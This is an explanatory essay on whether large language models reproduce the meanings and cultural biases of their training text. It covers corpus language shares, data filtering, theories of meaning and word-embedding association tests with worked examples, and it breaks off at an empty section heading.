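# Whether Large Language Models Reproduce the Meanings in Their Training Text, and What This Means for Cultural Bias

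## How a language model is trained, and whose text it learns from

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Such models power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers gather an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and adjust the model until it predicts that text well. The model's ability to use a word like "wedding" or "freedom" therefore comes initially from how people used the word in the corpus. Some communities wrote a great deal of that text, while others wrote almost none. Researchers have therefore asked whether models reproduce the meanings most common in their training text, and whether this amounts to cultural bias, meaning a systematic tilt towards one culture's meanings or values that misdescribes or disadvantages people of other cultures.

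### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the training text contains the sentence "The bride wore white", the model receives "The bride wore" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.10 to "white", 0.02 to "red" and almost zero to "seventeen". The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to "white", the token that actually comes next. It adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) slightly in the direction that reduces this penalty. Training repeats this process for trillions of tokens.

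Suppose a corpus held a hundred sentences with this opening, and eighty continued with "white" and twenty with "red". The average penalty is then −0.8 log p(white) − 0.2 log p(red), which is lowest when p(white) is 0.8 and p(red) is 0.2. So training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text. The proportions at actual weddings matter only as far as writers recorded them, and a corpus written mostly by British and American writers will underrepresent the red that many Indian and Chinese brides wear. Real corpora seldom repeat an opening a hundred times, so a model has to generalise from similar passages. It also uses everything earlier in the text, so a mention of Jaipur two paragraphs back should raise the probability of "red".

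When someone uses the finished model, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities. Because of these random draws, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, which makes rare answers rarer or more frequent.

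### From raw text to a chatbot

Most developers publish little about the steps in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs and other text, then on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve their mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given "What should I wear to a wedding?", a base model may add more questions, because questions on the web often appear in lists.

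Supervised fine-tuning turns the model into one that answers requests. Developers collect example requests, pair them with good answers, and train the model to predict the answers. Preference training comes next. People, or other models used in their place, compare several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Ettinger and colleagues finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success, for instance when its answer to a mathematical problem is correct.

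Pretraining and its two extensions took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training the larger Olmo 3 model, and the later stages took about nine. Nearly all of a model's exposure to how people describe the world therefore comes from the corpus. But the short later stages determine how it talks to users, and the people who write the example answers and rate the alternatives also have their own cultures. If a chatbot describes weddings as white, the cause may be the corpus, the fine-tuning, or both. Finding out requires a copy of the model from each stage, and few developers release all of these copies.

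### What is in the corpus

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers rarely use the archive in its raw form. Common Crawl lists several training sets that others have made from it, including Google's C4, the RefinedWeb set used to train the Falcon models, and Hugging Face's FineWeb.

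Common Crawl publishes the share of pages in each language. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well models handle the grammar of 30 languages, sets the figures for the March 2026 crawl beside the number of people who speak each language, first and second language together. Some of them:

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
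| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| French | 4.61 | 310 |
| Polish | 2.04 | 40 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 |

Little had changed by the July crawl. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English made up 40.58% of pages in that crawl, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. A language's share of pages does not closely follow its number of speakers. Polish has about a ninth as many speakers as Arabic but three times as many pages, and Icelandic has far fewer speakers than Tagalog but nearly four times as many pages.

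These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Common Crawl uses an automatic detector that can identify 160 languages, and counts each page only under its main language. *M-GATE* warns that the detector probably misses pages in scripts such as Khmer and Ge'ez. The percentages also depend on the unit of measurement. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) measured the volume of text rather than the number of pages, and put English at 45.14% and Chinese at 5.19%.

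More seriously, the crawl may not resemble the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages and Chinese for about 19%. If these estimates are roughly right, the share of English is about twice as large in the crawl as on the web, and the share of Chinese is about a quarter as large. Common Crawl (2024) has conceded that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and it now asks speakers of other languages to send in addresses of sites it has missed. The crawl is still more relevant than the web to the study of language models, because models train on what the crawler collected.

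### Filters

Developers throw out most raw crawl data because it is full of spam, menus and duplicates, but their filtering rules also change whose text remains. The makers of C4 removed pages using lists of blocked domains and a dictionary of offensive words. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the remaining English text leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American newspapers such as the *New York Times*. The same review reports that the multilingual version, mC4, nominally covers 101 languages. It has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 (a few novels' worth) of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

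Some filters deliberately remove text in languages other than English. In *about language distribution*, Leon-Leee asked what mix of languages one open training set contained. The maintainers replied that the Common Crawl part was English only. They had kept a page only if a classifier ranked English first with a score of at least 0.65, and had discarded the rest unprocessed. A rule like this is likely to lose pages that switch between English and another language, which is how many bilingual people write.

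Developers also repeat text they consider good. Ettinger and colleagues selected about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and used what they call quality-aware upsampling, so some documents count more than once. Such choices may well make a better model, but they also mean that the model learns the proportions of a collection edited partly according to the developers' idea of good writing.

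### Who writes on the web

The addresses of web pages give a rough idea of where they come from. In Common Crawl's figures for early 2026, 29.70% of pages have European domains such as .de or .pl, 8.89% have Asian ones, 2.97% have South American ones and 0.61% have African ones, though Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. The comparison is imperfect because another 45% of pages have .com or .net domains and could come from anywhere. But a very large share of those would have to be African for Africa's share of pages to match its share of the world's population.

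Lack of access is only part of the explanation. *M-GATE* suggests that Tagalog has so few pages because the Philippine internet is largely in English. Filipinos do write on the web, but much of their writing is counted as English in the language statistics.

Some training text comes from institutions that write to serve their own interests. State media outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the pages in the crawls from 2013 to 2020 that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) lists for FineWeb's English text. A growing number of web pages also contain text that AI wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of such pages in Common Crawl rose faster among English-only pages than among pages in other languages, by 3 percentage points a year in the first period examined and by 6 in the second, which ran to August 2026. Some developers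 add machine-written text deliberately. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. Any bias in an earlier model's writing can therefore enter a later model's training text.

### Why a corpus is not a culture

The part of a corpus written in a particular language, such as English or Japanese, is an unreliable record of the culture of the people who speak it, for several reasons.

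Most people publish very little, even in rich countries where nearly everyone is online, so public text comes disproportionately from journalists, academics, marketers and enthusiasts. People also leave much of their culture unwritten because everyone involved already knows it. For example, few families write down who sits where at dinner.

A corpus also contains views that its authors reject. An article that debunks the claim that vaccines cause autism puts the words "vaccines" and "autism" together as often as an article that makes the claim. A history of witch trials is full of accusations that the historian thinks are absurd. Counting which words occur together does not distinguish texts that endorse a view from texts that reject it. A language model also processes the surrounding sentences, so it can learn that "critics dismissed the idea that" changes the meaning of what follows. How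 well a given model does this has to be tested.

Outsiders write much of the text about some communities. English pages about kimonos include museum labels, travel guides and shop listings by people who have never worn one. A model could match such text perfectly and still describe the kimono as foreigners see it.

English has official, administrative or cultural standing in 88 countries and territories, among them India, Nigeria, Jamaica and Ireland, and the 41% figure for English doesn't show how the pages divide among them. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o's answers with national surveys of values. They favoured languages that belong mostly to one country, such as Indonesian, Burmese and Amharic, because text in a language that many countries share, such as Spanish, could carry widely varying values. That choice suited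 their purpose, but it also shows that a language label reveals little about which country a text comes from in the largest languages, where most of the training text is.

### Open and closed training data

Unlike these public collections, the training data for the best-known commercial models is mostly secret. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, that "the majority of pretraining data and our alignment data is in English", but it gave no percentages. Alignment data is the material used in the later stages of training. Meta published a breakdown by language for Llama 2 in 2023 but, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, released no technical report for its later flagship, Llama 4.

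Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. According to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so commercial pressure alone does not explain the low scores.

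Few models have published figures for the mix of languages in their training text, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) has a model generate text at random and counts the languages that come out. It checks this method against Llama 2, one of the few models with published figures. The method assumes that a model's output mirrors its training text, which can't be taken for granted when the question is whether models reproduce that text.

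Language models fall into three groups, depending on what their developers release. Outsiders can only send requests to a closed model and read its answers. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Google's Gemma 3, let anyone download the parameters and study how the model works inside, but do not release the training text. Developers of fully open models release both the parameters and the training text. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and their own Olmo as examples of fully open models.

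The Olmo models are the most useful for tracing meanings to their source. Ai2 (2025) released the whole 5.9-trillion-token training set, Dolma 3, together with the Olmo 3 models in November 2025, and Ettinger and colleagues added the intermediate versions from every stage of training. With a tool called OlmoTrace, a user can ask the model a question and then look up where in the training text it "may have learned" to produce parts of its reply, as Ai2 puts it. A match proves that the wording was in the training text, but not that it caused the reply.

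The drawback is that the Olmo 3 models are much smaller than the largest commercial systems. They have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues compare them with other models of similar size. An experiment on Olmo can show that a pattern in the corpus reached the model's answers. For a much larger model with a secret corpus and far more preference training, researchers can only infer from its answers whether the same happens.

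## What it means to reproduce a meaning

Even with a model, its whole training corpus and its answers to a thousand questions about families, a researcher can't tell whether the model reproduces the meaning "family" has in the corpus without first deciding what counts as reproducing it. At least five different things could count, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Five things a model might reproduce

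The simplest thing a model can reproduce is a string of words. Given "All happy families are alike", many models will finish the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, because the sentence appears in so many places on the web. This is memorisation, which means that a model retains specific wording or a specific pairing from its training text. We can infer very little from it about what the model will write when someone asks for advice about a sister.

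An association is a statistical tie between two words or ideas. If "family" often appears near "mum", "dad" and "kids" in the corpus and seldom near "clan" or "ancestors", the model will probably learn the same associations. An association is not a claim, so the tie between "family" and "violence" in English doesn't mean that English speakers think families are violent.

A conceptual frame is a way of presenting a subject that settles what the issue is, who acts in it and how to judge it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his brother wants money for a wedding. The chatbot could present this as a matter of the man's own budget and boundaries, in which he decides and a good outcome is one he won't resent later. It could also present it as a matter of what the household owes a younger son, in which the parents should help decide and a good outcome is one that meets the family's obligations.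 Both replies could use the words "brother", "money" and "parents" and advise him to pay, so counting words or tallying the advice would not reveal the difference.

Some frames are plainly hostile. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) cites Card and colleagues (2022), who measured the dehumanisation of immigrants by looking for passages that give groups such as Mexicans the properties of vermin or disease. Such a passage presents contamination as the problem, immigrants as the carriers and their removal as a cure, without the writer having to argue for any of it.

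A value or stance is a commitment about what is good or true, such as the view that adult children ought to support their parents. People who take different stances can still share a frame. For example, two columnists may disagree about whether parents should charge an adult daughter rent, while both assume that a household is a set of individuals with separate finances.

On some accounts, a speaker understands the word "family" if they know which groups of people it refers to, or can tell what someone wants when they use it. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a program trained on text can do either.

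### When most writers reject the stereotype

These distinctions matter most when a corpus contains a stereotype mainly because people attack it. Suppose a thousand passages mention the claim that girls are bad at maths, and in nine hundred of them the writer rebuts it.

A model trained on this corpus will complete "the myth that girls are bad at" with "maths". It will probably also associate girls with being bad at maths, and critics of the stereotype will have strengthened that association by repeating it, as with vaccines and autism. But if a user asks outright whether girls are bad at maths, the model should answer no, since nine in ten writers in the corpus take that stance. An association test would therefore find the stereotype in a model that rejects it when asked directly, and both findings would be correct.

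The frame is harder to spot than the stereotype. People who believe that girls are worse at maths and people who dispute it both treat a girl's marks as a matter of gender. A model that learned from both may bring up gender when a father asks how to help his daughter with fractions, perhaps by adding an encouraging line about women in science. That response rejects the stereotype but still treats her schoolwork as a matter of gender, which the model would never do if he asked about his son.

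The critics may influence what a model writes in some contexts but not others. Rebuttals mostly appear in essays about schools and prejudice, marked by words like "myth". A short story about a girl doing her homework has no such markers, so a model writing one might fall back on the association. Resnik reports that Hofmann and colleagues found a split of this kind in models current in 2024. After extra training against bias, the models described African Americans as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious" when asked openly, but they remained prejudiced against African American dialect. This shows that a model's stated view and its associations can contradict each other, though it doesn't show what was in the corpus.

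### Words and their company

Linguists studied meaning through text long before language models existed. The distributional hypothesis holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) traces the hypothesis to two linguists of the 1950s who meant rather different things by it.

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe language from its forms alone. In a 1954 paper he observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. From this overlap alone, a linguist can infer that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean the same thing and "lawyer" means something different. Harris knew that the method could fail. He noted that "bumped into a pole" could describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person. He also assumed that he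 was describing a single uniform dialect, but the sociolinguist William Labov later objected that most New Yorkers don't speak consistently even as individuals. The assumption fits a web corpus much less well, because the corpus combines text from places such as Lagos, Leeds and Los Angeles, where "family" can mean different things.

The hypothesis takes its slogan from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. He was discussing the word "ass", which often appears with "you silly" and "don't be such an". But he considered the words that usually accompany a word to be only one layer of its meaning. Another was the situation: who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are around them and what effect the words have. He also noticed that a word's usual companions vary between languages, and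 wrote that those of "Sunday" or "Friday" in English would separate them from the corresponding words in Chinese, Hebrew, Arabic or Hindi. By the same reasoning, a model could translate "family" correctly into Hindi and still surround it with translations of the words that usually accompany "family" in English.

Modern models do more than count neighbouring words. In Resnik's example, "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely occur together, but both occur near "outnumbered", and a model that has to compress its training text can connect them through that word. It can also connect words through longer chains, and so have an association that no single document contains. It still has access to Firth's situation only where somebody wrote the situation down.

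### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model can never learn meaning from text alone.

1. Meaning is a relation between a piece of language and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form, meaning the marks or bytes themselves.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.
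4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i from it. Words also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same each time they are used. The paper argues that this meaning must also connect to the world, for example by letting people test whether a sentence is true.

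A thought experiment supports the claim about insufficient information. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar-looking messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads sense into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

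The bear example is less convincing now than when Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the argument can reply that the web is full of such advice and that A's next emergency might be a stranger one. The argument is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from something beyond form, such as text paired with photographs or sentences labelled with their logical relations. Many current models train on images, and the later stages of training reward them for completing tasks, so the argument may no longer apply to them, though it still applies to a base model trained on text alone.

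Even there, performance can't easily settle the question. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from unpaired texts in two languages. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may then turn out not to require understanding. Because they allow for that explanation, the answer depends almost entirely on how meaning is defined.

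### Two replies

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen, because we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, bigger than a house, or made by ants from pheromones. These all share the same role, in that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in such relations to other concepts, and reference to things in the world is an optional part.

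Piantadosi and Hill also think text contains more information than the octopus story implies. Human concepts shaped the text, so it contains information about them, just as the moon's movements contain information about gravity. They concede that models lack a good deal, including knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words.

Under this theory, cultural differences would be part of meaning. If "family" gets its meaning from its relations to "marriage", "inheritance", "duty" and "home", a model that learned those relations mostly from American text has an American concept of family, even when it writes about families in Kerala.

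Critics doubt that models have conceptual roles in the sense the theory requires. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, which is more than having similar words in similar places. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even the word "and" means nothing when a model produces it, although "and" suits the theory best because its meaning is plausibly just its role in reasoning.

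In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a model's input is mere form. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

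A language model got the name from the same community's writing. Whether its words refer therefore depends on whether it counts as a member of that community, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can learn the link between words and the world. A model's words might have that link even if the model has learned nothing about it.

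One of their footnotes suggests that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave unsettled what its words refer to. For example, "public school" refers to an expensive private school in England and a free state school in the United States. When a user gives no hint of where they live, it may be indeterminate which kind of school the model's answer is about.

Researchers were split in 2022 on the wider question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey from that year in which about half of the specialists in natural language processing agreed that it could, in a non-trivial sense.

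### What a claim of cultural bias needs

A claim of cultural bias doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it concerns a systematic tilt in a model's output and the tilt's effect on people. In the octopus story, for example, A supplies the meaning of the replies and acts on them, so a bad reply could have hurt her however little the octopus understood.

The claim doesn't require a model to repeat strings from its training text either. A model could describe every family as a couple with two children without copying a sentence. Associations matter more, but most are harmless, like the one between "kimono" and "Japan". An association can do damage directly when software uses a model to sort people, such as by ranking job applicants lower because of their surnames. In ordinary conversation, the damage usually comes through a frame or a stance. The man with the expensive brother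 gets poor advice if it is based on the assumption that only his own budget counts, and he may not notice, since the assumption doesn't appear in the reply.

So a researcher who has found an association still has to show that it changes the responses users get. Researchers may be tempted to skip that step because testing for frames takes much more work than measuring associations numerically.

The dispute over reference does affect whether a model's account of a Yoruba wedding can be false. If the model's words refer to nothing, the account can't strictly be false. But readers will still take it to be about Yoruba weddings, and it will mislead them as much as a false account would. Whether misleading them this way is unfair is a moral question, which a theory of reference can't settle.

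### Definitions, facts and stereotypes

A more modest kind of understanding could still help prevent bias. A model that could distinguish a word's meaning from a prejudice about the people the word describes might learn to use the meaning and ignore the prejudice. Resnik argues in a position paper in *Computational Linguistics* that current training gives models no basis for making this distinction.

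His example is the word "nurse" in an American setting. A nurse is by definition a healthcare worker. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work, which merely happens to be true, and nobody minds if a person or a program relies on it. It also happens to be true that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a party guest who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit has done something objectionable. In the corpus, all three facts are just patterns. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of what nurses are and near "she" because of how society has divided up jobs, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting both.

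Resnik doubts that later training can repair this. Preference training replaces the biases of the many people who wrote the corpus with those of the far fewer people who rate the answers. The standard method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original state, since it might otherwise produce gibberish that scores well. Developers therefore can't push hard against the biases without risking the model's abilities.

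The argument is right about what pretraining rewards but less convincing about what models end up learning. Text contains more than counts of neighbouring words. People write dictionary entries, write "male nurse" much more readily than "female nurse", and argue about which generalisations are offensive. Predicting such text well might require a model to represent some of the distinctions. Mandelkern and Linzen make the related point that a language model should in principle be able to acquire connections between words, including inferences. Resnik acknowledges that he has no proof that models lack the distinctions. He replies that asking a model is no test, because it can give the right answer about a stereotype and still act on that stereotype, as the dialect experiments suggest.

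He also lists assumptions that may not hold in the future, including that pretraining uses a huge, unselected corpus and that the corpus contains only text. Training on images as well would drop the second assumption, but it might not weaken the association between nurses and women, since most photographs of nurses also show women.

### Models as records of culture

Some scholars think it is a mistake to start by comparing a language model with an individual speaker. In 2021 Underwood, who teaches English and information science, wrote *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* in reply to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues held that language models have no access to meaning. Underwood observed that historians regularly find meaning in things that no single person intended, such as nursery rhymes, genres and folktale motifs, and models could hold meaning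 in the same way.

He gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Artists discovered that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced a glossy, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many pictures online carry its name in their captions. By using the phrase this way, thousands of people had given it a meaning unrelated to the dictionary sense of "unreal", and CLIP had learned that meaning.

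In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know while leaving most of it out, and a model does something similar with text. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, adds that a technology is cultural when it changes how ideas pass between people, as writing did. The group also denies that such models are agents. That claim is harder to defend now that companies deploy models to carry out long tasks unsupervised, but the comparison with prices doesn't depend on it.

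Seen this way, a model has some cultural tilt by default, as any archive does. Farrell and colleagues explain that models are most accurate about situations common in their training text and least accurate about rare ones, and they worry that this could make culture more uniform. Underwood suggests that historians train several models on different sources and compare them, but someone who asks one chatbot a question has nothing to compare the answer with. An archive also usually records who wrote what, whereas a chatbot's answer normally doesn't name an author. People who rated earlier answers have also influenced its wording.

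An accurate record can also omit the meaning of what it records. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) draws on the distinction between thin and thick description that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A thin description reports what an observer can see or count, while a thick one supplies the context that makes it intelligible to the people involved. The paper's main example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand islanders crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. Described thinly, this is a baffling kind of trade. Bronisław Malinowski's thick description explained that the objects stood for achievement and social standing.

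Kommers and colleagues focus on cultural meaning, the significance a community gives to its symbols, and explicitly separate it from the debate over whether models understand. A raised thumb signals approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa, so its physical form doesn't determine its meaning. Household statistics likewise don't capture what "family" means to a community. A model could get every statistic about household size in Kerala right and still describe a grandmother who lives with her son as a burden on his marriage.

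They are nevertheless optimistic that language models, working with human experts, could produce thick description on a large scale, which used to require an anthropologist or a critic. Their position paper doesn't test whether models do this well. They also warn that a model might apply one culture's standard of meaning where it doesn't belong, and that fluent prose would make the mistake harder to detect than a bad statistic.

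## Associations between words in the corpus and in the model

Researchers were measuring associations between words before chatbots existed. They began with word embeddings, which are far simpler than language models. Embeddings take little compute to train, so researchers can delete articles from the corpus, retrain and see what changes. Hardly anyone has the compute to do that with a large language model.

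### Words as coordinates

A word embedding gives every word in a corpus a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, "doctor" and "lawyer" are close together because both appear near "work" and "job". GloVe, a widely used method from 2014, counts how often each word occurs near every other word and fits vectors that reproduce the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible.

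The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

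An embedding of this kind has only one vector per word, so the vector for "football" blends British and American usage. A large language model also turns words into vectors, but it recalculates them based on the surrounding text. Findings about these embeddings therefore may not hold for chatbots.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the standard test of association for embeddings. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets an association score:

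s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together)

Suppose we want to know whether an embedding associates British breakfasts with being ordinary more than it does Asian ones. X contains "toast" and "porridge", and Y contains "congee" (Chinese rice porridge) and "idli" (a South Indian steamed rice cake). To keep the arithmetic short, A contains only "ordinary" and B contains only "exotic", with the invented vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

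| Word | Vector | Cosine with "ordinary" | Cosine with "exotic" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| porridge | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| congee | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| idli | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The mean score is 0.44 for the British foods and −0.44 for the Asian ones, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.50. So d = 0.88 / 0.50, or about 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether such a result could be luck, Caliskan and colleagues divide the target words into two equal sets in other ways and count how often the difference is as large. Four words, fewer than real tests use, allow only six divisions, so luck would produce this result one time in six.

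A large effect size means that two groups separate cleanly relative to each other, but it shows little about how strong either association is. Scores of 0.168, 0.120, 0.080 and 0.032 would also give an effect size of 1.76, even though all four foods would be closer to "ordinary" than to "exotic" and the gaps between their scores would be a tenth as big. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

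### What the first tests found

Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign that people associate the paired ideas.

The researchers took a pretrained GloVe embedding, built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, and tested it with the psychologists' word lists. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (d = 1.50). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41), and male names were closer than female names to words about careers as opposed to family (d = 1.81). Every human association they tested appeared in the embedding. They warn against comparing these effect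 sizes with those from the human test, because the human test measures differences between people and theirs measures differences between words.

The embedding also reflected facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between a job's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women in 2015. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) As with Resnik's nurse example, the vectors alone don't show whether an association reflects a demographic fact or a prejudice.

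This was strong evidence that ordinary web text is enough to produce familiar stereotypes, but they were American stereotypes. In the paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) acknowledged that the text might be disproportionately American. They also had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus. The method works least well for people the corpus seldom mentions, and those are often the people who matter most to a study of cultural bias.

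### Checking embeddings against surveys

Sociologists who wanted to use embeddings to study culture needed to know whether the associations matched what people think. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) builds on the well-known result that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" therefore works as a direction for gender. The paper constructs a direction for class in the same way, by averaging differences such as "rich" minus "poor" and "richest" minus "poorest". The cosine between "opera" and this direction measures how strongly the corpus associates opera with the upper class.

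In one survey, 398 Americans rated 59 things, including foods, sports and kinds of music, on scales from 0 to 100 for gender, class and race. A typical question was how masculine a steak is. The correlations between the average ratings and the associations in four word embeddings were between 0.78 and 0.90 for gender and between 0.40 and 0.60 for class. For race, they ranged from 0.70 in an embedding trained on Google News to 0.17 in one trained on books.

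An association can agree with a survey and still be false. Black musicians in Detroit helped create techno in the 1980s, but techno fell towards the white end of the scale in both the survey and the Google News embedding. The embedding had reproduced the current associations of a public that has forgotten techno's Black origins.

Joseph and Morgan (2020) ran a broader check in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* They surveyed 247 people about 57 labels, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug", along seventeen dimensions, including age, gender, race, goodness and links to institutions like medicine. They compared this survey and three older ones with twelve public embeddings, using several measurement methods.

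They conclude that embeddings mirror surveys well on average, but this depends on which results are averaged. Over all the combinations they tried, the mean correlation was only 0.32. When they picked the best method for each dimension, the embeddings put 74.9% of the beliefs in their own survey in the right order relative to other labels, compared with about half by guessing. But they needed the survey to find the best method, so a historian studying the 1920s couldn't count on the same accuracy.

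Embeddings matched survey respondents' beliefs about gender much better than their beliefs about race. Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings did best on dimensions where respondents rated the labels very differently from one another, and their list had many gendered labels, such as "mother", "boy" and "lady". They suggest that a list with more racially loaded labels and fewer gendered ones might well reverse the result. Embeddings were also most reliable for extreme beliefs. They ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly on how strongly respondents associated such people with being Black, but did badly on "liberal". Embeddings are most likely to get milder assumptions about a group wrong, and these may do more to shape everyday advice.

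### Removing articles from the corpus

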